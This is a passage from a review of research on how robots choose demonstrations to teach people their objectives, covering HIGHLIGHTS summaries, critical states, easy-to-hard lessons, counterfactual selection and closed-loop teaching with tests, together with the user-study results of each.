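In the HIV task, people did significantly better with the summary designed for copying (p < 0.001). Afterwards, 78% described some form of copying, such as looking for the chart most like the new one, and only one person described the goal of the treatment. This is the study's clearest evidence that a summary works better when it suits how people reason.

The benefit was about one more correct answer out of nine. The choice of questions probably exaggerated this benefit, since SCOT's summary lowered the score of the simulated learner who copies by 34 percentage points on these nine questions but by only 13 over all the unseen states. The summary for copying was also more varied. It showed 12 separate states, while SCOT's showed four runs of three consecutive states, which probably resembled each other. People may have benefited from seeing a wider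 range of cases, as they seem to have benefited from coverage in the driving study.

In the grid, the two summaries worked equally well. A mixed group could produce this result. If half of the people had copied perfectly and half had inferred perfectly, the table implies averages of 50% and 56%, even though each half would have done far better with the summary suited to its method. But Lage and colleagues also found no difference between the summaries among the 20 people who described inferring a goal. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Either summary may also have been enough to show people the policy's goal, because many of them noticed that it headed for the nearest blue tile.

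People fell well short of a simulated learner with the right summary, partly because they used different features. In the grid task, some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that its choices depended only on colour. In the HIV task, some compared the overall shape of the charts. These habits may also have helped, since people in the grid task did better than either simulated learner with the wrong summary.

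### What self-reports can show

In the grid task, the 20 people who described inferring a goal got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for the 11 who described copying. This is the largest difference in the study, but both groups were small, and well over half of the answers were too vague to classify.

The classification is uncertain. One researcher labelled the answers and another checked the labels. They counted "I tried to use the nearest tile as a guide" as copying, but labelled "I looked at what they did in the squares around it" as vague. They also labelled one person's answer vague, though that person had looked at which colours the agent preferred to move towards, which sounds a lot like inferring an objective. The published list of answers has 14 people labelled as copying in the grid task, not 11.

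Even with perfect labels, the comparison wouldn't show that inferring the objective made people more accurate. People who studied the grid carefully were more likely to notice the blue tiles, predict well and write a clear answer about the tiles, while those who rushed were more likely to do badly and write that they had followed the arrows. People also wrote their answers after making all their predictions, so they may have described a method they worked out only at the end.

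Predictions are better evidence if the test includes cases where copying and inferring lead to different answers. The slot-machine experiment did this by including players with different tastes. An equivalent check for the robot studies would compare each participant's answers, including the wrong ones, with those expected from a learner who copies and from one who infers. Huang's 2019 thesis made a similar comparison using the average ratings from the driving study, and a model that combined copying and inferring matched them best.

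People may well switch between copying actions and inferring objectives. *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* reports two brain-imaging studies, the second a preregistered replication of the first. In both, people sometimes repeated another person's choices and sometimes based their own choices on that person's goal, and they relied more on the goal when it was a more reliable guide.

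This would explain the difference between Lage and colleagues' two tasks. In the grid, people could see the whole world and knew how moves worked, so they could plan a route to a blue tile. In the HIV task, one participant wrote that they didn't even know whether a high bar was good or bad, and people in that position can't plan. Lage and colleagues also suspect that familiarity matters. If so, car passengers, who know how roads work, should be closer to the people in the grid task. But passengers don't know which features the car's objective includes, and the driving study suggests that people rely on remembered manoeuvres even on a road.

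### Showing the moments that matter

A robot that doesn't know how its observer learns can choose demonstrations in another way, by showing the states in which its choice of action makes the most difference. This is the idea behind HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare to the videos that sports scouts put together from a player's games. The importance of a state s is

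I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the total score that the agent expects after taking action a. For a driver who wants to leave the highway, the exit is an important state, because missing it means a long detour. A turn in a city is unimportant if the next turn leads to the same place just as quickly.

The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and calculates the importance of each state it reaches. In the experiments, the summary held five clips, each 40 states long, so that viewers could see what led up to the important moment and what followed. Once the summary is full, a new state replaces the least important one only if it is more important. This can produce five clips of much the same event, so Amir and Amir also wrote a version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and replaces that one if the new state is more important.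 Less important but different moments can then stay in the summary.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Pac-Man players that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Participants saw summaries of two players and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better one. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice with HIGHLIGHTS were 2.4 times those with random clips and 12 times those with clips from the start of the game, where the best player took risks that made it look reckless. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the more diverse version of HIGHLIGHTS did better than the original on the hardest pair, the players trained for 200 and 400 games. Its summary of the weaker player included a clip of a ghost catching that player.

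The participants were poor judges of how much they had learned. In the first experiment, when they chose between the players with 400 and 2,000 games of training, HIGHLIGHTS made them more accurate than random clips did, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it has left out.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use a similar measure but compare the best action with the average one. A state is critical if

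max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

for some threshold t. Suppose that one state has four actions worth 10, 10, 10 and 0, and another has four worth 10, 0, 0 and 0. Both have an importance of 10 under HIGHLIGHTS. On the second measure, they score 2.5 and 7.5, because in the first state almost any action will do. Amir and Amir had noted this weakness in their own measure, since the worst action may be one that no agent would ever consider.

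Critical states are meant to help people decide whether to use a robot at all and when to take over from it. In a first study, Huang and colleagues gave 72 people information about a computer player of Pong, a simple video game in which paddles hit a ball back and forth. One group read only that it won 95% of the time. The others saw sets of critical states assembled by hand, each set with at most one error. People trusted the player much less if they saw it make a wrong move (p < 0.0001). Their trust did not fall significantly when the set left out a state that should have been critical or included one that shouldn't have been. An omission is informative only to someone who thinks about how the robot chose what to show, and these viewers mostly didn't seem to. Almost half of those who saw the player do everything right would still have taken over at a critical moment.

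The second study used two neural networks that steer a simulated car on a highway. Network A had more than three times as much training as network B. They crashed about equally often, once every 700 and 640 time steps respectively, but B failed in some simple situations that A could handle. Sixty people saw ten critical states for each network, a minute of ordinary driving, or a set of random states. They then said how likely they would be to take control in various situations.

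People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from B than from A (p = 0.001), and the other two groups were not. Trust ratings followed the same pattern, but the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.1). People who had seen critical states were also less likely than the other groups to take control from either network. That is good if the car can handle the situation, but B couldn't handle at least two of the seven critical situations in the test. Since the main result combines all seven, it shows that people could tell which network was worse, but not that they knew when to take control.

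### Competence and trade-offs

These summaries work well for showing whether a robot can do its job but less well for showing how it weighs one aim against another, because people can usually infer little about the weights from a choice between very unequal options.

In the earlier example, the merging car's score is −c × closeness − delay, with a true c of 1 and candidates of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. The two options differ by only 0.2 points in situations A and B, so each situation has an importance of 0.2, but an exact learner can work out from the two together that c is 1. Suppose we add a situation in which another car is right alongside. Pulling out has a closeness of 5 and a delay of 0.1, and waiting has a closeness of 0.1 and a delay of 0.7. The scores are −5.1 and −0.8, so the importance is 4.3, and HIGHLIGHTS would show this situation first. But a car with any of the four values would wait,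 so the observer learns nothing about c. The observer does learn that the car won't drive into its neighbour, which is worth knowing about a newly trained network.

For the same reason, HIGHLIGHTS can make very different agents look alike. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents tend to agree on which states are important, such as those where they reach the goal or escape danger. If they also act alike in those states, their summaries will look similar even if one agent is much better overall.

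Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, directly tested whether people can infer priorities from such summaries. They trained four simulated cars with different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the car prioritised or whether it was indifferent. Among 127 participants, those who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos did no better than those who watched randomly sampled moments. In a similar study of Pac-Man with 159 people, HIGHLIGHTS did help (p = 0.002). The Pac-Man clips seem to have shown behaviour that revealed the priorities. For example, one participant noticed that the player went for a power pill, ate it and turned around.

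Other participants saw still images with bar charts that split the expected score into its parts, such as the part from speeding up. In both studies, they did better than the people who watched videos. One of the cars got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Of the people who watched its HIGHLIGHTS videos, 26% could tell which mattered more, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers. Of those who saw bar charts for the same moments, 55% could. Septon and colleagues suggest that HIGHLIGHTS didn't help in the driving task because the cars had few different ways to behave. The study did not include demonstrations chosen to teach the weights, so it doesn't show that a machine-teaching lesson would have done better.

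### Where these methods stand

Summaries are a small part of the research on explaining agents that learn by trial and error. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counts 29 works that summarise a policy and 88 that try to make the policy itself readable, for example by turning it into a decision tree. Thirteen of the 29, including HIGHLIGHTS, Lage and colleagues' summaries and the journal version of the driving study, show sequences of behaviour, and another eight show critical states.

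Few user studies have compared these methods with each other. Of the 238 papers in the survey that are directly in the field, only 55 ran a user study, and only 55 compared their explanations with those from another method. Researchers who do compare methods still often use HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline. *From Actions to Words* (2025) used it as the baseline for summaries written in ordinary language. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compared it with a tool that lets people search for particular behaviour, in a study where participants looked for faults in a simulated highway driver. HIGHLIGHTS was chosen there partly because it is quick to compute and works in the highway setting, where some other summary methods struggle. It also needs only the agent's estimates of how good each action is, whereas SCOT needs an objective that is a weighted sum of known features.

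## Ordering demonstrations by difficulty, 2021 and 2022

Two examples, one on either side of a threshold, are enough to teach it, but human teachers don't seem to start with them. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Mutlu and Zhu (2011) asked people to teach a threshold to a robot and found three strategies. One of them fits curriculum learning, which starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones. None of the teachers started at the boundary, according to the lecture slides *A Computational Teaching Theory*.

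SCOT, Brown and Niekum's algorithm, also tends to select demonstrations close to a boundary, where a slightly different objective would have led to different behaviour. One demonstration may carry several constraints. For example, the delivery robot's ten-action trip around the mud puts a lower limit on the mud penalty and another on the value of the delivery. An exact learner gets both limits from a single viewing, but a person has to notice the shorter route through the mud, count the actions on each route, and then separately compare making the delivery with giving up. A second, similar demonstration might help that person, but SCOT would leave it out as redundant.

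### The delivery robot's two limits

The delivery robot's two-action detour and its drive through the mud, where a detour would have taken four actions, limit the mud penalty from both sides. If a is the penalty on each action and m the penalty on entering mud (1 and 3 for this robot), the limits are

2a ≤ m and m ≤ 4a

(The second environment has two patches of mud, but the direct route must cross only one of them, since crossing both would cost 6 points and the detour only 4.)

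Each inequality describes a half-space, and the table shows both half-spaces on a grid of possible penalty pairs. "Detour" marks pairs that fit only the detour, "through" marks pairs that fit only the drive through the mud, and "both" marks the overlap.

| | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 3 | a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 12 | detour | detour | both | both |
| m = 10 | detour | detour | both | both |
| m = 8 | detour | both | both | both |
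| m = 6 | detour | both | both | through |
| m = 4 | both | both | through | through |
| m = 2 | both | through | through | through |

The overlap is a wedge that widens as the penalties grow. The robot's own weights lie inside it, and so does the pair a = 2 and m = 6, which leads to the same behaviour. On a grid, two routes between the same points always differ in length by an even number of actions, so a choice about a single patch of mud can't narrow the wedge further.

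### From easy to hard

In education, scaffolding means helping a learner with a task that is still too hard for them, for instance by simplifying it at first. In 2021, Lee and colleagues applied this to robot demonstrations. They assumed that the more weights a demonstration rules out, the more effort a person needs to understand it. They therefore measured a demonstration's difficulty by the area of its behavioural equivalence class, the region of weights that it leaves possible. A large area means an easy demonstration. Their algorithm builds a lesson as follows:

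1. Run SCOT and keep its demonstrations for the end of the lesson.
2. Rank all the robot's possible demonstrations by area. The delivery world has 25,600 of them.
3. Group them into clusters of similar area, and use only every other cluster, so that each step in the lesson is a clear step in difficulty.
4. Draw some candidates at random from each of these clusters. Keep the ones that look most like the neighbouring demonstration in the lesson, and choose the simplest.
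5. Show the demonstrations in order from the largest area to the smallest, followed by those from SCOT.

The fourth step is meant to isolate one trade-off at a time. Ideally, the robot and the package are in the same places in two consecutive demonstrations, but the second has one more patch of mud and the robot takes a different route. The viewer can then see that the extra patch caused the change. The algorithm measures similarity by counting the visual elements that differ between the two grids. It measures simplicity by counting elements such as patches of mud, because mud that isn't in the robot's way could distract people or suggest a false pattern.

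### The 2021 studies

Lee and colleagues tested these ideas on 162 people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies, and divided them into nine groups of 18. Everyone learned about three grid worlds: the delivery world, one with two goals of different value, and one in which the robot could pick up a skateboard that reduced the penalty for each later action. Plain coloured shapes replaced the mud and other objects so people couldn't rely on what they already knew about mud. The instructions named the features but not their weights. After each lesson, participants took the robot's place in six new grids. An answer counted as correct only if it earned the highest possible score.

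The first study, with 54 people, compared SCOT's demonstrations with the same number of less revealing ones, two or three per world. People who saw SCOT's demonstrations got 61% of the tests right, compared with 65% for moderately revealing demonstrations and 67% for the least revealing. The differences were not significant (p = 0.30), and the groups were so small that the study could reliably detect only differences of nearly one standard deviation or more. But SCOT's demonstrations showed no sign of the advantage they would have given an exact learner. The more a set of demonstrations revealed in theory, the less informative people found it (p = 0.04). Lee later wrote in a doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024), that SCOT's demonstrations had led to the poorest learning. They did produce the lowest average score, but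 that could be due to chance.

In the second study, 108 people saw five demonstrations per world. One group saw them from easy to hard, another saw the same ones in reverse, and a third saw only hard ones. Half of each group saw demonstrations chosen for simple, similar visuals, and the other half saw demonstrations with cluttered, dissimilar visuals.

Overall scores did not differ significantly among the three kinds of lesson (p = 0.98). Easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy lessons led to nearly identical results, so there is no evidence that the order mattered. On the hard tests, people who had seen only hard demonstrations got 46% correct, compared with 34% for people who had easy-to-hard lessons (p = 0.05). The hard-only group did slightly worse on the easier tests, but not significantly.

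The visuals did matter on hard tests, where people who saw simple, similar demonstrations got 45% right and those who saw cluttered, dissimilar ones got 31% (p < 0.001). There was no difference on easy or medium tests. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of careful design, because the algorithm made the second group's demonstrations as cluttered and dissimilar as it could. A comparison with ordinary, unselected visuals would show how much a robot gains from choosing them well.

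People also found the simple, similar demonstrations more puzzling and more tiring. Participants couldn't replay earlier demonstrations, and some thought that two nearly identical grids were the same grid and that the robot had changed its behavior for no apparent reason. Lee and colleagues suggest putting such pairs side by side with a border around the patch of mud that differs.

### Why area is a poor guide to difficulty

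The easy-to-hard lessons may not have started with examples that people found easy, so the failure of that order doesn't rule out a benefit from starting with easy examples. In the 2021 worlds, the robot could quit at once if the task wasn't worth the effort. A demonstration of quitting often gives only one constraint, which leaves half of all possible weights, so the algorithm ranked it as easy. In pilot tests, people found it very hard. Lee suspects that they concentrated on how the robot should do the task and didn't ask whether it should do it at all. The researchers removed by hand the lessons that showed the robot quitting early on, so participants saw only some of the algorithm's lessons. The later studies dropped the option to quit.

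A more general problem is that the area of a demonstration doesn't depend on what the observer has already seen. If the robot repeats a demonstration, the algorithm assigns the second showing as much information as the first.

The two mud demonstrations show how much this can matter. Doubling both penalties changes nothing, so only the direction from the origin to the point (a, m) counts, and an angle is enough to describe it. Suppose an observer knows that actions are costly but knows nothing about mud, which the robot might even like. The possible directions then cover 180 degrees. Counting only the inequalities above, the possibilities shrink as follows:

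| Demonstrations seen | Directions left |
|---|---|
| None | 180° |
| Drive through the mud | 166° |
| Two-action detour | 27° |
| Both | 13° |

If the drive through the mud comes first, it rules out very little, because an observer with no reason to expect a detour sees the robot taking the shortest route. After the detour, the same drive cuts the remaining possibilities by more than half, because many people would by then expect the robot to avoid mud again. A ranking by area alone would put the drive first, as the easier demonstration, where it is least informative.

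### Showing what the observer doesn't expect

In 2022, Lee and colleagues changed how the robot values a demonstration, making the value depend on the counterfactual, the behaviour that the observer expected instead. For example, the drive through the mud would surprise an observer who has just seen the two-action detour, so the robot shows that drive next.

The earlier algorithms also compare the robot's path with alternatives, but a person would be unlikely to think of them. The algorithms change one action and then let the robot follow its optimal policy from wherever it ends up. In the environment with two patches, this can produce a path that steps around the mud and then goes back through it, which no objective in the delivery world would lead to. The full detour, which a person might expect, is left out because it differs from the robot's path by more than one action. The robot can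 therefore overestimate what a demonstration teaches by including comparisons that nobody makes, or underestimate it by missing the one that people make.

The new method takes its comparisons from the objectives that the observer might currently believe in. For a possible set of weights θ′, the robot works out the trajectory ξ^θ′ that a person who believed in θ′ would expect. If the robot then shows its own trajectory ξ*, the person learns that

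θ · (φ(ξ*) − φ(ξ^θ′)) ≥ 0

or, in words, that the true weights θ must score the robot's trajectory at least as high as the expected one. If the two trajectories have the same feature totals, the bracket is zero and the demonstration teaches nothing.

The robot builds the lesson one demonstration at a time:

1. Start with the region of weights that the observer might believe in. In the study, the robot assumed only that people knew actions were costly.
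2. Draw a sample of weights from this region.
3. For every possible demonstration, work out what a person with each of the sampled weights would expect, and collect the resulting constraints.
4. Show the demonstration that shrinks the region by the largest factor.
5. Update the region and repeat until no demonstration would shrink it further.

In the mud example, the detour shrinks the region by a factor of 6.8, while the drive through the mud shrinks it by a factor of only 1.1, so the robot shows the detour first. The drive then shrinks the remaining region by a factor of 2.1. Lee and colleagues use the factor because the absolute reduction in area can be misleading. Halving a region that is already a thin sliver removes hardly any area, but it may resolve an important uncertainty about one of the weights.

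The car in the 2017 driving study also updated its estimate of what the observer believed, but it kept the same 1,000 candidate objectives throughout, and few of those may still be plausible later in a lesson. The 2022 robot draws new candidates from the remaining region, so it can keep making finer distinctions. However, it again assumes an exact learner.

The method always picks the most informative demonstration, which is often the most surprising, so it doesn't start with easy ones. Lee and colleagues therefore added a way to introduce features gradually. The delivery world now had a battery charger as well as mud. The robot first shows demonstrations that reveal only how it weighs mud against actions, then ones that reveal how it weighs charging against actions, and finally ones that involve all three. It has to start with two features because a weight has meaning only relative to another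 weight. The number of feature combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method would need a shortcut for a robot with many features.

### Measuring how hard a test is

A robot that knows which demonstrations are informative can also estimate which test questions are hard. In 2021, Lee and colleagues used the area of the correct trajectory's equivalence class. If many different weights lead to the right answer, a person can get it right with only a rough idea of the objective. In 2022 they added the observer's beliefs:

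difficulty = 1 / area of (B ∩ C)

B is the region of weights that the person might believe, and C is the region of weights that lead to the correct answer. A test is harder when their overlap, B ∩ C, is smaller.

As a test, the environment with the four-action detour is easy by the 2021 measure, because the correct answer, driving through the mud, fits 166 of the original 180 degrees. But for someone who has seen only the two-action detour, that answer fits 13 of the remaining 27 degrees. If every direction is equally likely, that person has a 47% chance of predicting the drive correctly, compared with 92% for someone who has seen no demonstrations. Participants in the 2017 driving study had shown the same pattern.

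Both measures predicted how well people did:

| Measure | Easy tests | Medium tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, area alone | 89% | 68% | 36% |
| 2022, overlap with beliefs | 86% | 71% | 40% |

People were also less confident on harder tests in both years. However, the 2022 study did not test the advantage of taking an individual's beliefs into account, because the researchers calculated difficulty using the same B for everyone, a person who knows only whether each feature counts for or against the robot. In both years, they picked tests from well-separated levels of difficulty, so the measures may be less accurate for tests that are closer in difficulty.

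### The 2022 study and its mixed result

Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people for the new study and excluded four with extremely low scores. Each of the four groups saw demonstrations chosen by either counterfactual selection or the 2021 method, with features introduced either gradually or all at once. The three worlds were the delivery world, a world with two kinds of penalized tile, and a skateboard world that now also had a path where each action carried a smaller penalty. Participants saw five demonstrations in each of the first two worlds and seven in the third, and could replay any of them. In each world, all four lessons gave an exact learner the same amount of information by the end, so any difference in scores had to come from how people learned.

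Overall, people did about equally well with either way of selecting demonstrations (p = 0.49). On hard tests, people taught with counterfactual selection got 44% right, compared with 37% for the others (p = 0.048). On easy tests, they got 83% right, compared with 90% for the others (p = 0.002). They also reported more mental effort and replayed the demonstrations slightly more often. Introducing features gradually had no significant effect (p = 0.18), perhaps because three features were too few for it to help.

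The averages hide a difference between the groups:

| Selection | Features introduced | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Gradually | 91% | 45% | 68% |
| Counterfactual | All at once | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| 2021 method | Gradually | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| 2021 method | All at once | 91% | 39% | 67% |

The drop on easy tests came entirely from the group that had counterfactual selection without the gradual introduction of features, which did significantly worse on those tests than each of the other three groups. Surprising demonstrations may therefore do no harm when they involve only a few features at a time. But this group's lesson was also unusual because the researchers lengthened it. It would have been shorter than the others, so in two of the three worlds they had the robot choose demonstrations with 70% of the maximum information. The group that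 had both new methods got the highest average score and reported the most effort, but the four groups' overall scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.12).

### Competing explanations

Lee and colleagues think the first few demonstrations may have been too far from what people expected. Lee's thesis connects this to the zone of proximal development, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can manage with help but not yet alone. On this view, a demonstration has to be surprising enough to teach something, but not so much that the viewer can't make sense of it. The study did not vary how surprising the demonstrations were while holding everything else constant, so it can't show how much surprise is too much.

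Memory could also explain the result. The demonstrations that mattered for easy tests came early in the lesson, and those that mattered for hard tests came late. Lee notes that people who remembered the later ones better would do well on hard tests and badly on easy ones. By contrast, someone who had narrowed down the weights enough to pass the hard tests should have passed the easy ones too. The 2021 result for people who saw only hard demonstrations also fits the memory explanation, since those demonstrations resembled the hard tests.

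People's comments suggest that they used both inference and memory. Two coders sorted 47 comments from the 2021 studies. One counted 25 that sounded like inferring an objective and 7 that sounded like copying, and the other counted 27 and 9. In the study with two or three demonstrations per world, about a third of the comments sounded like inference, compared with about two thirds in the study with five. People may need to see several examples before they look for an objective. However, the instructions told them that the score was a weighted sum of named features, which probably encouraged them to think about weights.

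The type of world made a large difference as well. When Lee reanalysed the data for the thesis, the main effects from both years turned out to be significant only in the skateboard world:

| Comparison in the skateboard world | Hard tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2021: simple and similar visuals vs cluttered and dissimilar | 62% vs 33% | |
| 2021: only hard demonstrations vs easy to hard | 61% vs 39% | |
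| 2022: counterfactual selection vs 2021 method | 49% vs 27% | 59% vs 77% |

A person can judge a detour around mud by looking at the squares nearby, but they have to compare whole routes to decide whether the skateboard is worth fetching, and the best options may differ by a fraction of a point. Lee concludes in the thesis that carefully chosen demonstrations help most where the trade-offs are subtle. Lee made these comparisons after seeing the results, and only one of the worlds showed the effects, so it's not clear which feature of that world was responsible.

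When a lesson is fixed in advance, the robot also can't slow down for someone who has missed an early point. It models the observer as having learned from each demonstration, and chooses later ones on that basis. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, therefore put tests between the demonstrations so that the robot could check what the person had learned before moving on.

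## Lessons that test the learner, 2022 to 2026

A fixed list of demonstrations can fail a person who misses an early point. Suppose somebody watches the delivery robot's two-action detour without noticing that it went around mud. Next, the robot drives through the mud, a demonstration it chose to surprise a person who now expects detours. This person still expects the shortest route, so they learn almost nothing from seeing the robot take it. The robot then moves on to battery charging as if it had taught both limits on the mud penalty.

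*Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) suggests that something like this may explain the worse results on easy tests in 2022, because the lesson became difficult early and gave people no feedback on what they had missed. A robot can find out where a person is stuck by letting them ask questions or testing them.

### Letting people choose the examples

*Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) presents AI Teacher, a program that lets a user set up a situation on screen and see which action the robot takes. The program also selects examples itself. It models the user's beliefs as probabilities over 24 to 32 candidate objectives, each of which assigns the robot's own weights to the features in a different order. Each example lowers the probability of the candidates that would have led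 to a different action. AI Teacher searches several examples ahead, whereas the method in the 2017 driving study chose only the best next demonstration at each step.

Twenty-four people used the program to learn about three simulated robots. A rescue robot puts out a fire, clears debris, picks up a patient and visits a hospital, in that order, and avoids a pond. A navigation robot heads for the nearest odd-numbered door, and a recycling robot picks items off a conveyor belt. For each robot, participants could see up to 25 examples, each showing one state and the robot's action in it. With one robot they saw only examples chosen by the method from the driving study, with another they requested every example themselves, and with the third they divided the 25 between their own requests and AI Teacher's choices. They then answered 20 multiple-choice questions about what the robot would do.

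People predicted the robots' actions better when they could divide the budget than when they only saw examples chosen for them, with the largest gap for the recycling robot (90% correct against 68%). Across all three robots, however, the method of choosing examples did not significantly affect how well people predicted actions (p = 0.17) or ranked the robot's aims (p = 0.22). It did affect how they rated the experience (p = 0.049), and 92% said their own requests were important to their learning.

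The study was small for its question. Each person met each robot under only one condition, so the 90% and the 68% come from eight people each. The two conditions also used different algorithms to choose the computer's examples, in addition to differing in whether people could request their own. People who requested all 25 examples did about as well as those who divided the budget, which suggests that they could find useful situations without help. The abstract mentions a saving in time, but everybody had the same number of examples, and the reported results compare scores and ratings.

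Requests also have a limit, because people have to suspect a gap in their knowledge before they can ask about it. Qian and Unhelkar give this as the reason for mixing the two kinds of example. One participant used the computer's examples to think of new cases and then tested those cases with requests. Participants found the navigation robot the hardest of the three, even though it has only 400 states and the recycling robot has about 80,000. The navigation robot sometimes drives backwards, and a person who has never imagined this has no particular reason to set up a situation in which it happens. Participants in the driving study who had only seen the car merge ahead and felt sure that it always would would likewise have had no particular reason to look for exceptions.

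### A learner model that survives a wrong answer

A test can expose a gap that the learner doesn't suspect. But the robot then needs a learner model that can account for a wrong answer, and the exact learner of 2021 and 2022 can't. For example, a person might think the mud penalty is either 1 or 3, when each action carries a penalty of 1. The two-action detour shows that the mud penalty is at least 2, so the exact learner rules out 1. If the person then sends the robot straight through the mud in a test where the detour would again take two actions, that answer fits only a mud penalty of 2 or less. This rules out 3 as well, so the model has no possible beliefs left for the person.

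Lee and colleagues replaced the exact learner with a particle filter, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity with many guesses. Each particle is one set of weights that the person might think the robot has, with a probability attached. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so each particle is a direction in weight space, or a point on a sphere.

A demonstration still produces half-space constraints, one for each route that the person might have expected instead. But the filter doesn't delete the particles on the wrong side of a constraint. It multiplies the probability of each particle x by

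1 if μ · x ≥ 0, and exp(κ μ · x) if μ · x < 0

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Here μ is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing into the half-space that fits the demonstration. All the particles on that side keep their full probability. On the other side μ · x is negative, and the factor shrinks as the particle gets further from the boundary. The number κ (kappa) sets how fast it shrinks. An infinite κ would give the exact learner again, and a κ of zero would describe somebody who learns nothing.

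With κ = 4, and with penalties of 1 and 3 equally likely at first, the detour multiplies the probability of a penalty of 1 by 0.28 and leaves the probability of 3 unchanged. The robot then gives a penalty of 1 a probability of 22%. If the person gives a wrong answer, the robot updates in the same way but reverses the constraint, so that it favors weights that would have led to the person's route. This multiplies the probability of 3 by 0.57, and the probability of 1 rises to 33%. The robot is now less sure that the person understood the detour, but it keeps some of what it assumed before.

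Some answers conflict so badly with the robot's estimate that nearly all the particles end up with tiny probabilities. If the particles' total probability before rescaling falls below a threshold, the robot resets the filter. A milder problem arises when a few particles hold most of the probability. The filter measures this with the effective number of particles, 1 / Σ p², where p is the probability of each particle. This number is 100 for a hundred equally likely particles and 1 when a single particle has all the probability. When it gets too low, the filter draws a new set of particles that favours the likely ones.

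To choose a demonstration, the robot again compares its own route with those the person might expect. It samples from the likelier particles and picks a few that lie far apart, each time adding the one furthest from those already picked. Neighbouring particles usually predict the same route, so picking distant ones covers more of what the person might expect.

### The teaching loop

The lesson comes in batches of related constraints, such as the lower and upper limits on the mud penalty. They introduce the features gradually, as in 2022. For each batch, the robot in the 2024 study goes through these steps:

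1. It shows demonstrations that add one constraint at a time.
2. It gives one or more diagnostic tests, in which the person draws the robot's route in a new environment. These environments look unlike the demonstrations and contain distracting clutter, so that copying is harder.
3. If every answer is right, it goes on to the next batch. After a wrong answer, it shows the correct route and how the person's route differs from it.
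4. It compares the two routes to find the constraint that the person missed, and gives a remedial demonstration of that constraint in an environment with as little clutter as possible.
5. It sets a remedial test. If the person fails this too, the demonstrations stop, and the robot gives only further tests with feedback until the person gets one right.

The particle filter takes in every demonstration and every answer along the way.

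Because of the fourth step, two people who fail the same test may get different help. In a test with a two-action detour around a patch of mud, a person who drives through the mud has missed the lower limit on the mud penalty. If the detour takes four actions and the person still takes it, they have missed the upper limit, and another demonstration of the robot avoiding mud would strengthen the mistake. An answer may also reveal an older misunderstanding, so the missed constraint may not belong to the current batch.

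In the last step, the robot relies on what psychologists call the testing effect, in which people often learn more when they spend part of their study time answering questions rather than all of it reading or watching.

### What the loop changed

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people through Prolific and taught them about the delivery world and the skateboard world. One group had the full loop. A second group had the diagnostic tests and the feedback on wrong answers, but no remedial demonstrations or tests. The third group saw a fixed list of demonstrations chosen by the 2022 method. Leaving out two people from the full-loop group left 68 in each group.

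Everyone then predicted the robot's route in six new environments per world. The researchers scored each prediction by its regret, here meaning the reward lost by following the person's route. They report the overall averages and two of the figures for the skateboard world. The values marked "about" are calculated from those and the average for each world.

| Average regret | Full loop | Tests and feedback only | Fixed list |
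|---|---|---|---|
| Both worlds | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Skateboard | 0.33 | about 0.4 | 0.62 |
| Delivery | about 0.15 | about 0.17 | about 0.22 |

Regret was 43% lower with the full loop than with the fixed list (p = 0.027). Most of the reduction came from the skateboard world, where the difference was 0.29 points (p = 0.014), compared with about 0.07 in the delivery world. The skateboard world is the harder task and the only one in which the methods of 2021 and 2022 had made a clear difference.

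The study doesn't show which part of the loop produced the gain. The group with tests and feedback but no remedial steps did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, though its average was much closer to that of the full-loop group. The average was 0.13 lower with tests and feedback than with the fixed list alone, and a further 0.05 lower with remedial steps added. Practice may explain some of the gain, because the final exam involved drawing routes, which the groups with tests had done throughout the lesson, while the fixed-list group had only watched.

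The comparison was fair in one respect, since all three groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, 11 in the delivery world and 22 in the skateboard world. But the full loop, by design, gave learners who kept failing extra tests until they succeeded, which the fixed list did not. Part of the loop's benefit may therefore come from giving struggling learners more teaching, and not only from better use of the same amount.

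People didn't notice the improvement. Their ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ significantly between the three kinds of lesson (p = 0.41), nor did their ratings of how much each step had helped (p = 0.22). They did rate their understanding of the delivery world higher than that of the skateboard world (3.90 against 3.34 out of 5), so the ratings did reflect some differences. Each participant had seen both worlds but only one kind of lesson, so they had no other lesson to compare it with. A car manufacturer will therefore learn more by asking passengers to predict the car's next merge than by asking whether they understand the car.

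In the skateboard world, people who got tests and feedback but no further help rated the lesson less usable than people with the fixed list did (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5, p = 0.006). Several of them wrote that they wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Lee and colleagues suspect that people get frustrated when they learn of a gap in their understanding and then get no help closing it.

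### Asking people to correct the robot

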